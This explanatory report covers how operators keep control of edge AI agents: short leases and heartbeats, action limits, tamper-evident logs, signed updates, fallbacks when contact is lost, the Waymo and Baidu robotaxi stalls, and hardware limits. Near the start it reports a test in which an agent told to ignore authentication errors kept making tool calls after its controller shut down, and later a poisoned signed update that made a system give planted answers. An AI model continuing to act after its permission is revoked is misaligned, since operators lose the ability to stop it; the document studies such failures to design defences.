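In a test with five agents, Deochake shut down the controller and counted the calls the others still made to their software tools. With one-hour tokens, they made 175 more calls in 44.7 seconds and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. The rate was about four calls a second in both cases, so heartbeats reduced the number of calls only by stopping the agents sooner. The test used a 20-second limit, and at the recommended 40 seconds the same agents could make about 160 calls.

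The location of the check also mattered. Deochake instructed one agent to ignore authentication errors and keep working. When the only protection was filters in the agent's own software, the agent made 20 successful calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, all ten of its attempts failed, because the receiving service decided whether to accept them. At the pumping station, the lease check therefore belongs on the small computer in front of the relay, which also checks the fencing tokens.

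Unlike the code reviews and database queries that Deochake's agents performed, a pump that is already running needs no further requests. The service checks the heartbeat when an agent makes a new request, so the relay's computer must switch the pump off when the lease ends, without waiting for a command.

The drawback of the short limit is that healthy agents freeze after 40 seconds without contact, which Deochake calls unacceptable for critical work. The limit would barely cover the 35.7-second home blackout that Zhan and colleagues reported, and might not if the last heartbeat was several seconds old when the blackout began. Occasional lost messages are less of a problem. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, the system wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. An operator can also issue heartbeats in advance for a planned disconnection or add a grace period, but either would also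 give a rogue agent more time.

### Limiting the amount of work as well as the time

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) expresses the harm an agent can do during a lease as the agent's speed multiplied by the length of the lease. In a simulation, an agent that performed 100 operations per time step completed 6,000 unauthorized operations under a 60-step lease. When a revocation message was sent immediately, the agent still completed 500, because the message took five steps to arrive. When its permission covered only 50 operations, it could complete no more than 50, whatever its speed.

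*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), from the OpenID Foundation, which develops online identity standards, also recommends limiting the number of operations. It calls revoking permissions that agents have passed on offline a "largely unsolved" problem.

A limit on the number of commands would do little at the pumping station, since a single "switch on" can flood the site. A limit in cubic metres would work better. If the agent may add 20 cubic metres after minute 2, when the tank holds 64, the pump stops at 84. A pump five times as powerful would also stop at 84, whereas the 10-minute lease would let it overflow the tank in under four minutes. But a volume limit never expires, so an agent could use its allowance days later under different conditions. It makes sense to set both limits and have the pump stop at whichever it reaches first.

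*Authority at Commit Time* (2026) argues that when the central authority is unreachable, work should pause rather than continue on stored permission, because continuing avoids a visible outage but lets records diverge unnoticed. The argument concerns business systems, where a pause mostly causes delay. Meyer and Larmanjat, writing about machines, want the agent to keep working.

Whether an agent should be allowed to act while out of contact probably depends on the action, even on the same machine. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) proposes to limit offline operation by lease, by capability and by class of risk. Under such limits, an agent at a pumping station could read the water level and stop the pump at any time, but would need a current lease to start it.

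Some actions can safely have long leases. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) describes chargers that store more than 25,000 accepted cards and contracts, along with payment tokens that stay valid offline for a set period. A cancelled card might still work during an outage, but the loss would usually be no more than the price of the electricity.

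### Keeping a record until the link returns

A disconnected device can store its log and send it when it reconnects, a method called store-and-forward. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security recommends this for devices with intermittent connections, and advises larger organizations to sign the stored logs. A digital signature shows which device wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since, but an attacker who controls the device can sign false entries.

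Missing log entries are harder to detect than altered ones. Many audit systems use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a digital fingerprint based on the one before, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. Shaw (2026) explains in *No Decision Without a Record* that if the newest entries disappear, the remaining chain is shorter but still valid.

Shaw tested a service that decides whether an agent may use a tool. The service saves each decision to permanent storage before returning it, and gives no decision if the save fails. Shaw ran it 70 times with 13 kinds of fault, including crashes, partitions and full storage. Across 155,946 requests, every decision the service returned was in the log. A weaker version, which confirmed entries before they were safely on disk, lost seven decisions over five runs, and the log's checks did not detect the losses.

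The log can also include decisions that did not reach the agent in time. In Shaw's tests, 287 requests received no answer but still appeared in the log, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the agent's software had stopped waiting. An entry that permits the pump to start therefore does not prove that it started. To check, the operator can compare the log with readings from a flow meter or a counter on the relay, which would also help reveal missing entries.

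On Shaw's laptop, the service could handle about 58 decisions a second for one customer, far more than a pump needs. Shaw did not test power cuts, which matter more for a remote device than for a data centre. Storage can also run out. If the station writes one 500-byte entry a second, it produces about 43 megabytes a day. A memory card can easily hold that, but the entries would fill a microcontroller's 512 kilobytes of working memory in 17 minutes.

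Designers must decide what happens when the device cannot record a decision in the usual way. Shaw's software can either refuse the action or write a note to a local journal, allow the action, and send the note later. Refusing keeps the record complete, but at the pumping station, refusing an order to switch off the pump just because the log was full would be a mistake.

### Checking software and rules on site

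A disconnected device also has to enforce its rules without help from the cloud. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* warns that such devices cannot rely on the cloud for live threat detection, policy updates or revocation. It recommends checking attestation and provenance before a device receives sensitive material such as passwords or model weights. Attestation is a hardware-backed report of which software is running, and provenance is evidence of where a model or file came from and how it was built. Both checks are necessary because an approved computer can still load a harmful file, and a file's provenance does not show whether the computer running it is compromised.

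Microsoft advises treating the release of this material as a renewable lease that ends when new evidence no longer matches the approved state. It also advises that risky operations wait or undergo a fresh check if the hardware cannot provide acceptable evidence, but it gives no measurements of how well this approach works. During an outage, a local checker can only compare the device with the approved state it last received, so the device will still pass if engineers discover a flaw in that version while the link is down.

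New rules may reach an isolated device on a memory stick or through a brief connection. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) tested such updates on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer. The system answered questions from a stored set of documents and did not control a machine. Each update was a signed package of documents that took about 4.5 milliseconds to verify.

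Checking only a package's signature and its files' fingerprints let through six of the nine attacks that the researchers tried. The system blocked those six once it also checked the package's version number, expiry date and compatibility, and whether the publisher had revoked it. Checking the version number prevents an attacker from reinstalling an old package whose signature is still valid.

None of the checks could detect false contents. The researchers put false information into a correctly signed package and asked 30 questions that the system had previously answered correctly. The system then answered none correctly, and 14 answers contained the planted information.

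Expiry dates for rules involve the same compromise as leases for actions. A 30-day limit prevents a station from using old rules for a year, but leaves it with no valid rules if nobody can reach it for 31 days.

### When devices run different versions

In a large fleet, some devices will miss each update. Suppose an operator sends new software, a new model and new rules to 1,000 pumping stations, and 5% of stations miss each one at random. About 85.7% of stations (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) would receive all three, leaving roughly 143 running a combination that the operator did not intend and may never have tested. In practice, the same badly connected stations would probably miss all three. Fewer stations would then be out of date, but those would fall further behind with every release.

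An order that is sensible under the planner's version of the rules can be harmful at a station with a different version. If new rules lower the maximum level from 95 to 85 cubic metres, the planner may plan as if every station will stop at 85, but a station with the old rules will continue to 95. To prevent this, the planner could attach a minimum rule version to each order, so that an outdated station rejects it. Shaw's service similarly checks before every decision that two of its own components have the same version of the policy.

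Operators need to know which software and model versions each device has. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security suggests that devices report fingerprints of their built-in software and models along with their other data. A device that is out of contact cannot report, so the operator's list shows only the versions the device had when it was last online.

An agent can also follow outdated rules when its connection is working. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes an agent at a financial company that kept requiring extra identity checks from customers after the company had dropped the requirement. The new document had arrived, but a person had not yet approved it for use. The company's monitoring did not detect the problem, which an internal audit later found. The proposed fix is to send affected cases to a person while approval is pending.

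An operator can limit how long a fleet runs outdated rules by renewing leases only for devices that report the current version. With 10-minute leases, no pumping station could run under withdrawn rules for much more than ten minutes, even if it never received the update. But a station with a slow connection would also stop until it had installed the new version. The operator can reduce this disruption by accepting both versions for a few days, unless the old one is dangerous.

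## What a machine does when it loses contact or needs help

When the lease runs out at the pumping station, the pump stops. Stopping is usually right for a pump that fills a tank, but a pump that keeps a basement dry has to keep running, because the water rises if it stops. Designers have to choose a fallback (what a system does when its normal way of deciding is unavailable) for each machine, and often for each situation the machine can get into.

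A machine can stop, hold its last setting, return to where it started, continue with reduced ability or hand control to a person. The table gives a case for and a case against each choice. The examples come from general engineering reasoning, not from tests of edge agents.

| Fallback | Where it works | Where it does harm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A pump filling a nearly full tank | A pump draining a basement during a storm |
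| Hold the last setting | A medical pump giving a steady dose of a blood-pressure drug | The station's filling pump, which floods the site after 20 minutes |
| Return | A drone above open fields | A drone that took off from a boat which has since moved |
| Continue with reduced ability | A car that has lost its cloud link but can still see and steer | A car whose cameras are failing in fog |
| Hand over to a person | One car with an unusual question and a free helper | A whole fleet with the same question at once |

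### Drones, medical pumps and cars

A drone held up by rotors would fall if it switched off when it lost contact, so its operator chooses a lost-link procedure before take-off. In a common procedure, the drone waits a few seconds in case the signal returns, climbs to a preset height, flies straight back to the recorded take-off point and lands.

A drone's automatic return after losing contact depends on assumptions the operator made beforehand. A preset height of 30 metres may clear the trees on the way home but not a 45-metre crane. A drone that is 1,200 metres away and flies at 12 metres per second needs 100 seconds to return in still air. Against a headwind of 9 metres per second, it advances at only 3 metres per second and needs 400 seconds, which may be more than its battery allows. Radio interference that cuts the control link and triggers the return can also block the satellite signals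 the drone uses to find its position, so it may be unable to return.

Landing on the spot avoids the flight home, but the drone may be over a lake or a motorway. Hovering only postpones the decision. Large drones that share the sky with other aircraft also need to be predictable, because air traffic controllers can clear a path for a drone that has lost its link only if they know where it will go.

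Infusion pumps deliver drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, and two identical pumps can need opposite fallbacks when they lose contact with the nurses' station. A pump delivering a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure should hold its last rate, since a sudden stop could kill the patient, but one delivering a strong opioid should stop if the patient's breathing is slowing. A pump needs information about both the drug and the patient to respond correctly.

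When the pump in an automated insulin system loses the glucose sensor's readings, it usually stops adjusting the dose and returns to a preset background rate. This is generally reasonable for a few hours. But if the patient's blood sugar was already falling when the readings stopped, even the background rate may be too much insulin.

A car can stop, but not instantly. At 25 metres per second, with moderate braking of 3 metres per second squared, it needs 25 ÷ 3 = 8.3 seconds and 25² ÷ (2 × 3) = 104 metres. While stopping, it still has to sense the road, steer and brake. Where it stops also matters, because stopping on a railway crossing, for example, creates a new danger.

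### Fail-safe and fail-operational designs

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a fault puts the machine into a safe state, meaning one it can enter and stay in with acceptably low risk. Train brakes are the classic example, because air pressure holds them off and a burst hose makes them clamp. The pumping station could use a relay that opens when it loses power, which would stop the pump even if all the software had failed. The same relay would be a hazard on the basement pump, because the basement could flood if the pump stopped.

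A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault. Machines need this when they cannot quickly reach a safe state. An airliner in flight cannot stop, so its flight controls have several computers, and if one fails the others carry on.

A spare computer helps only when the fault that disables the first does not also disable the spare. Suppose each of two controllers fails once in 1,000 trips. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same trip once in 1 million trips (1,000 × 1,000). But if 2% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as a shared software bug, both fail about once in 50,000 trips (1,000 ÷ 0.02), or twenty times as often.

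Many machines need some of each design. The car above has to be fail-operational for 8.3 seconds just to stop, and for longer to get off the road. Switching to a smaller local model is also an attempt at fail-operational design, and it works only as well as the smaller model does.

Safe states can expire, too. A parked car on an empty road is safe only until the traffic arrives.

### Does stopping in a traffic lane count?

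In automated driving, the safe state is called a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state a vehicle should reach when it cannot continue its trip. SAE J3016, the engineering standard that defines the term, sorts automated driving into levels. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over when the system requests it, while a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without that person. Waymo and the Chinese company Baidu both classify their robotaxis as level 4.

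The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes in *Comparing Robotaxis* that the model example has always been a stop on the shoulder or somewhere else outside an active lane. Smith thinks a car that pauses in a traffic lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3. Smith also thinks the concept has become "rather hopelessly confused", and reports in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* having pushed for four years to add a minimum standard that such a stop would have to meet.

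Some people in the industry see a stop on the spot as the safety system working as intended. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) cites an unnamed insider who, after Baidu's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, called the stop an active strategy for keeping the system safe and compared it with Waymo's cars in San Francisco.

Stopping in the lane makes sense for a car with faulty sensors, which might do more harm by crossing two lanes to reach the shoulder. Some roads also have no shoulder. Stopping in the lane is much harder to justify when the car's sensors and steering work and it is only waiting for an answer from a person, because it could still pull over.

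The two sides also seem to be considering different risks. A stop in a lane may well protect the passenger from a wrong move by the car, but it can harm the drivers behind and the patient in a delayed ambulance. That harm grows quickly when many cars stop at once, and the standard's definition is not much help there because it concerns a single vehicle.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its robotaxi passenger service, that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 PM.

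Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes, though, a car first sends a request to Waymo's remote assistance staff to confirm that it can cross safely, and waits until somebody answers.

The filing gives this sequence of events:

- **Noon** The first signals fail, and for several hours the cars cross dark junctions without notable trouble.
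- **3 PM** Waymo begins to call some cars back to the depot because its own buildings have lost power.
- **5 PM** Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual number, answers slow down, and some cars stand still at dark junctions.
- **5:55 PM** Waymo suspends the service and hurries to park its cars or bring them back.
- **Next day** The service resumes, except where the power is still out.

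Waymo does not explain why the surge came five hours after the first signals failed.

Over the eleven hours, the fleet logged 1,593 stops in the affected area. The commission counts a stop only if it lasts at least two minutes and the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of cases the car then drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the others. Because there were 829 cars, at least 764 of the stops involved a car that had already stopped once. Together the cars stood still for at least 53 hours (1,593 × 2 minutes), and probably much longer. The commission's judge asked how long the stops lasted, but Waymo gave no durations in its answer.

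Waymo cautions that some of these stops had causes other than dark signals, such as congestion, erratic drivers or an ordinary wait behind another vehicle. It also notes that without an expert review of each stop, nobody can be certain that the car needed help. In an earlier blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo reported that its cars had successfully crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The 1,593 stops are therefore a poor measure of how well or badly the cars handled dark junctions.

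Both of Waymo's accounts describe a backlog of requests and slow answers, and neither mentions a lost connection. Before Waymo gave its explanation, Smith suggested three possible causes and labelled them as speculation. The power cut might have disabled the wireless network, the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or the company might have lacked a good system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's explanation fits the third best, although a shortage of helpers would have looked much the same to people on the street. In either case, the cars could sense the road and drive, and the main failure was the wait for human help.

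### How the queue grows

An invented company shows how quickly such a queue can build up. It has 70 helpers on duty, and each needs 30 seconds to deal with a request, so together they clear 70 × 2 = 140 requests a minute. If a blackout causes 200 requests a minute, the backlog after *t* minutes is

B(t) = (200 − 140) × t = 60t,

and a new request must wait B(t) ÷ 140 minutes before a helper looks at it. After ten minutes the backlog is 600 requests, and the wait is 600 ÷ 140 = 4.3 minutes.

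After 4 minutes and 40 seconds, the backlog reaches 280 and the wait passes two minutes, California's threshold for a reportable stop. From then on, every new request leads to a reportable stop. If the surge ends after ten minutes and requests fall to 100 a minute, the helpers reduce the backlog by 40 a minute and need another 15 minutes to clear it.

The calculation leaves out two effects. A waiting car sends no new requests, so the queue grows more slowly. But it can also block other cars, which then need help too. Smith noticed in pictures from San Francisco that some robotaxis were blocking others, so helpers might have had to free certain cars first. If a system handles each request separately, in order of arrival, helpers could spend time on cars that are still blocked.

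Before the blackout, 70 helpers would have looked like plenty. Suppose the company has 4,000 cars and each independently sends a request once every 40 minutes on average. The helpers would then receive an average of 100 requests a minute. Busy cars and quiet ones would nearly cancel out, so the standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, would be about the square root of 100, or 10 requests. Requests would exceed the helpers' capacity of 140 a minute in only about one minute in 16,000, or once in eleven days, and the helpers would clear the small excess in the next minute.

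That calculation fails as soon as the cars have a reason to send requests together. For *n* cars, the standard deviation grows by a factor of

√(1 + (n − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between any two cars' requests, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always together). Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in any pair of cars, gives √(1 + 3,999 × 0.01) = 6.4. The standard deviation rises from 10 requests to about 64, so 140 requests a minute is now an ordinary busy minute.

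A blackout is a shared cause of this kind. It puts many cars in front of dark traffic signals within the same hour, and because the cars all run the same software, they tend to send the same question. Human drivers also hesitate at a dark junction, but they don't all ask the same office for help. A larger fleet makes the surge larger, because the requests no longer average out.

For the same reason, an average response time is a poor guide to response times on a bad evening. Waymo's statement that remote advice arrives within seconds on average could be true over a year that included 20 December.

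### What the city objected to

San Francisco's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. The county transportation authority (SFCTA) says people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. That matches the filing, since the remaining 4% of 1,593 stops is about 63. But the authority seems to have confused stops with vehicles when it said more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, because only 829 cars were in the area.

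The city's more serious complaint concerned emergency services. At least three Waymo cars got in their way, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. Waymo's filing mentions only two cars that emergency workers moved themselves. The 96% can include cars that held up an ambulance before driving off by themselves.

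City agencies also had trouble reaching Waymo. The surge that delayed answers to the cars also delayed answers on the hotline for emergency crews, and in one case a response took almost an hour. City officials argued that removing vehicles was not their job, and Waymo's representatives agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to do it.

Waymo did not tell the supervisors how many remote helpers it has for each car, how long its cars had obstructed traffic or when it would have more capacity. Without the number of helpers per car, nobody outside the company can repeat the calculation above with real numbers.

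Waymo apologized, and one of its managers took "full responsibility for the communication gaps", according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). A month earlier, however, Waymo had told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issues for the commission's current rulemaking to address.

### Fixing the queue

Waymo's main remedy is to reduce the number of requests. It can now tell its cars that a region is blacked out, so they don't need to contact remote assistance at each dark signal. It has also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, so staff can react before the queue gets long. Other changes include more training for the people who answer the emergency hotline and a way to deal with the most urgent problems first.

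The invented company can be used to compare the options.

| Change | Requests a minute | Answers a minute | Backlog after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 140 | 600 |
| 20 more helpers | 200 | 180 | 200 |
| 20 seconds for each answer instead of 30 | 200 | 210 | None |
| Outage information that halves the requests | 100 | 140 | None |

Extra helpers are useful only if they are already at their desks when the surge begins. Faster answers leave helpers less time to look at the junction. Outage information seems the best of the three options because it addresses the shared cause directly, with one message replacing hundreds of separate answers.

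Dropping the confirmations removes a safety check, though, which Waymo describes as a precaution from its early deployment. How much safety is lost depends on how often helpers held a car back, and Waymo doesn't give that figure in either of its accounts. The message also has to reach the cars, so it would not help in a blackout that took down the mobile network too.

Another possible remedy is to limit how long the car waits for an answer. After, say, 30 seconds without one, it could pull over, or cross as at any four-way stop if the way was clear. Pulling over early would lead to some unnecessary stops, and crossing without an answer would sometimes skip the check when it was needed. The limit should probably be shorter for a car in the middle of a junction than for one at the kerb.

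Cars that do need retrieval must wait again, this time for crews who have to drive through the same traffic. If 63 retrievals took 45 minutes each and a company had ten crews, the work would take 63 × 45 ÷ 10 ≈ 284 minutes, or nearly five hours. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, have called for emergency planning that covers lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and overwhelmed retrieval crews.

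### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The following spring, robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan, in central China. Police began to receive reports at 8:57 PM, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The next morning, they said they suspected a system failure and reported no injuries. Reuters' *Robotaxi outage caused by 'system failure'* cites a traffic police officer who said at least 100 cars had stopped. Passengers could open the doors from inside, but some stayed in the cars because of the heavy traffic around them.

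*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) includes an account of the evening from one passenger, Lu Guanggu, whose car stopped on an elevated section of a ring road. Calls to customer service went unanswered, and after about half an hour a recorded message in the car attributed the stop to a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The trip, which normally takes 20 minutes, lasted nearly two hours. Online videos showed other drivers rear-ending stopped robotaxis.

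FintecDaily repeats another passenger's account from Red Star News. The screen in that car displayed a message that the driving system had a fault and that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody had come after ten minutes, the passenger pressed the emergency button. An employee answered within seconds and said there was a network fault, and the passenger got out.

Many commentators concluded that the cars had lost their link to Baidu's computers and stopped as a precaution. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a communication breakdown was more likely than a failure of the driving software. Analysts quoted in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) said the cause could be either a cloud communication problem or a flaw in the algorithms. By July, 数智研究社's commentary *萝卜快跑武汉"趴窝"百日* (2026) presented the lost link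 as fact without giving a source.

The lost link remains a conjecture. It would explain why so many cars stopped at once, and it fits the recorded apology passengers heard, though the recording doesn't establish the cause. A faulty update or a mistaken stop order from a central computer could also halt a hundred cars together. Some details suggest that contact was not completely lost. At least one emergency call went through quickly, although it may have used a separate connection. Lu's car moved off the carriageway after the emergency system responded, so it could still drive.

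A lost link could have been more serious for Baidu's cars than for Waymo's because of how Baidu helped them remotely. When Smith compared the two services in early 2025, Baidu's remote staff took over the steering, brakes and accelerator, while Waymo's only gave advice. Remote driving needs a continuous connection with little delay. Smith did not know what a Baidu car would do if no remote driver responded. If the lost-link theory is right, the Wuhan incident showed what it would do, and the cars needed a fallback that could take them to the roadside without outside help. A draft Chinese standard completed in June would require this kind of fallback.

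The official investigation has not publicly established why the cars stopped. Wuhan's transport bureau promised on 2 April to publish its conclusions. On an earnings call in May, Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, referred only to "system and operational complexities" that appear at larger scale, according to MarketBeat's *Baidu Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). FintecDaily reported that, as of 5 September, Baidu had not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed. The established facts are that at least 100 cars stopped, many in traffic, and that the police suspected a system failure.

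The consequences reached the whole industry. At the end of April, Bloomberg's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reported, citing unnamed people, that the authorities had stopped issuing new licences, so companies could not add robotaxis, start new test projects or expand to new cities. Reuters could not immediately verify this (*China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage*). Some cities began issuing permits again after an industry-wide review ended in late June, according to unnamed sources in The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026).

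In August, Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan's outer districts, and the company changed the risk notice in its app. The notice now lists network faults, lost communication and power failures among the known risks that passengers accept when they order a ride. It warns passengers that such a stop could happen again, but other robotaxi companies can't use it to check whether their own cars have the same weakness.

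## How memory, heat and battery limit an agent

A machine with a perfect connection can still fail because its hardware cannot keep up. An edge agent has limited memory, cooling and energy, and an emergency can use up all three at once.

### Reading the prompt and generating the reply

A language model works in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt, which for an agent includes its instructions, recent sensor readings and the latest request. Many tokens are processed in parallel, so prefill speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can calculate. During decoding, the model generates the reply one token at a time.

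Decoding is slow mainly because of memory. To produce a single token, the chip normally has to fetch all the model's weights from memory, do a small calculation with each, and then fetch them all again for the next token. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the chip can fetch per second, and it sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token.

A model with 3 billion weights, quantized to an average of 4.5 bits each, occupies 3 billion × 4.5 ÷ 8 bytes, or about 1.7 gigabytes. If the memory delivers 50 gigabytes a second, the model can generate at most about 30 tokens a second, so a 60-token command takes at least 2 seconds. If heat cuts the speed by 40%, that minimum rises to about 3.4 seconds.

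The ceiling applies when the chip serves one request at a time and reads every weight for every token. A device can exceed it with a model that uses only part of its weights for each token, or with software that drafts several tokens and checks them together.

A chip's advertised computing power is a poor guide to how fast it generates tokens. In *LLM Inference at the Edge*, Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested the Hailo-10H, a dedicated AI chip rated at 40 trillion operations a second. Their model had 1.5 billion weights and needed roughly 3 billion operations per token, so the chip's rated computing power would allow about 13,000 tokens a second, but it generated 6.9. The researchers attribute this mainly to the chip's memory bandwidth, although their software also ran part of the model on a slower processor.

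Even a full description of the hardware may not predict how fast a model will run. *Transferable Latency Prediction for Fast LLM Screening on Heterogeneous Edge Devices* (Tu, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that estimates how long a model would take on a phone. When the program had only fixed facts, such as the type of device and the size of the model, its estimates of prompt-reading time on a Pixel 8 Pro were worse than guessing the average every time. When it also had live measurements of the phone's condition, its estimates accounted for about 97% of the variation. Engineers therefore need to time a model on the actual device, under the conditions in which it will be used.

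### How a long context fills the memory

While a model reads and writes, it stores intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Engineers call this store the key-value cache, and it grows with the context, meaning all the text the model is currently working with. For most models its size in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens.

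The 2 is there because the model stores two lists of numbers, the keys and the values. Each layer keeps several sets of these lists, called key-value heads, and the head size is how many numbers each list contains.

Tummalapalli and colleagues used Qwen 2.5, which has 28 layers, 2 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At two bytes per number, its key-value cache needs 2 × 28 × 2 × 128 × 2 = 28,672 bytes per token. They limited the context to 2,048 tokens, which takes about 59 megabytes. At the model's full 32,768 tokens, the cache would take 940 megabytes, more than the roughly 840 megabytes needed for the weights at 4.5 bits each.

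A long context also slows decoding, because the chip has to read the cache as well as the weights for each new token. If it reads 50 gigabytes a second, this model's maximum speed would fall from 59 tokens a second with an empty cache to 28 with a full one.

When the memory runs out, some programs drop the oldest text, which often includes the instructions. Suppose the agent at the pumping station has a limit of 2,048 tokens. Its rules come first and take up 300, and a sensor report adds 150 every minute. Eleven reports fit, since 300 + 11 × 150 = 1,950. The twelfth brings the total to 2,100, and the program starts to delete the rules, perhaps including the one that forbids filling the tank above 95 cubic metres. The agent would keep running without any error message. A better program keeps the rules and drops old reports, but it might lose the reading that showed when a leak began.

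The operating system may also shut the agent down to free memory. The agent then has to restart, and on the Hailo chip the model needed almost 12 seconds to load and begin its first reply. The agent may also change models without notice, as the phone agent in the home testbed did when too much sensor data made it switch cloud providers.

### Twenty replies in a row

Chips heat up as they work. When they get too hot, the device slows them down to prevent damage, which is called thermal throttling. Phones are especially prone to it because they have no fan.

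Tummalapalli and colleagues measured the effect on four devices in a room at about 22°C. Each device generated the same kind of long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between runs. The last column of the table is based on the sustained speed and excludes the time needed to process the prompt.

| Device | Fastest run, tokens per second | Sustained speed, tokens per second | Time to generate a 60-token command |
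|---|---|---|---|
| iPhone 16 Pro | 40.5 | 23.7 | 2.5 seconds |
| Samsung Galaxy S24 Ultra | 12.2 | 10.4 | 5.8 seconds |
| Laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050, on battery | 138.9 | 131.7 | 0.5 seconds |
| Raspberry Pi 5 with the Hailo-10H | 6.9 | 6.9 | 8.7 seconds |

The iPhone began to warm up after two essays, which took less than a minute, and during the last four runs it was 41.5% slower than at its peak. The paper is inconsistent about how quickly it slowed, with a loss of about 40% within three runs in the abstract but about 27% in the discussion.

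The Galaxy's sustained speed was about 15% below its peak, but only because the researchers kept it cool by turning the display off, limiting the context and making the phone read the prompt in small pieces. In earlier runs without these restrictions, the phone had forced its graphics processor down to its lowest speed. Reading in small pieces meant the phone needed 91 seconds to get through a 258-token prompt, which is too slow for an agent that has to react to anything urgent.

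The Hailo chip was the slowest and by far the steadiest. Its speed varied by less than 0.2% between runs, and it never throttled. It takes 72 seconds to produce a 500-token reply, which is too slow for conversation but acceptable for a daily report. A steady speed is also useful in a controller, because the designer can work out in advance whether the chip will always be fast enough.

The researchers tested only one unit of each device, with one model and one prompt, and each device ran different software. The essays ranged from 564 to 1,789 tokens, so some devices worked much longer per run than others. The results are good evidence that a phone's first reply can be much faster than its twentieth, but weaker evidence about which brand is better.

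### Hot surroundings

An agent's hardware may have to run in places much hotter than a 22°C room. Lu, Wang and Liu (2026), in *ThermE*, cite temperatures of 61 to 80°C for a vehicle in direct sunlight, and a self-driving car's computer may sit in the trunk. They placed an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact computer with a fan, in a chamber at 48°C and ran a model with 8 billion weights on it for 150 minutes.

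The device ran at full speed for the first 22 minutes, while the chip's temperature climbed to 98°C. It then slowed its graphics processor by 6.7% and, a minute and a half later, its main processor by 3.5%, with further cuts after that. Between minutes 45 and 150, the wait for the first token was 2.43 times as long as normal, while each later token took only 11% longer. The processors did not return to full speed until the researchers restarted the computer.

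A ten-minute test would have missed all of this. Reading the prompt slowed much more than decoding, probably because it depends more on processor speed, whereas decoding depends more on memory. An engineer who measured only tokens per second would have seen a slight slowdown, although the agent was taking more than twice as long to begin each reply.

Moving work to another part of the same chip does little to prevent overheating, because the Orin's main processor, graphics processor and memory share one cooling system. When the researchers loaded only the graphics processor, the main processor warmed by 0.86 degrees for every degree the graphics processor gained. Heat from a language model running on the graphics processor can therefore slow down a safety check running on the main processor.

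Lu and colleagues' remedy, also called ThermE, is a program that forecasts the chip's temperature and adjusts processor speeds and workload before the device's built-in protection takes over. At 65°C, 5.7% of requests missed their target times with ThermE, compared with 31.4% under the standard controls and 12.3% under the best alternative. ThermE achieved this by making better use of a fixed cooling capacity, even though the chip ran hotter than under the standard controls and first throttled after 30 seconds instead of 63.

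Even with ThermE and the fan at full speed, hot air slowed a larger model. With a 512-token prompt, the wait for the first token rose from 4.4 seconds at 30°C to 6.7 seconds at 70°C, and the time for each further token rose from 0.17 to 0.29 seconds. Generating a 60-token command would therefore take about 14 seconds at 30°C and 24 seconds at 70°C. If a chip stays too hot despite throttling, the device can shut down.

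### Energy budgets

A device that runs on a battery has an energy budget. If the battery holds energy *E*, the device draws power *P* while waiting and an extra *Q* while the model runs, and the model runs for a fraction *f* of the time, the battery lasts for

T = E ÷ (P + f × Q).

Suppose a power cut leaves a pumping station's controller on a 20-watt-hour backup battery. The controller draws 2 watts while waiting and another 6 while the model runs. On a quiet day the agent makes one 3-second decision a minute, so the model runs 5% of the time. The average draw is then 2 + (0.05 × 6) = 2.3 watts, and the battery lasts 20 ÷ 2.3 = 8.7 hours. If an emergency keeps the model running constantly, the battery lasts 20 ÷ 8 = 2.5 hours. A battery sized for quiet days would therefore run out in less than a third of the planned time.

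In a test by Tummalapalli and colleagues, an iPhone used 5% of its battery to write 20 essays, which works out to about 400 essays per charge. An agent that produced one reply of that length every minute would drain the battery in under seven hours, even if the phone did nothing else.

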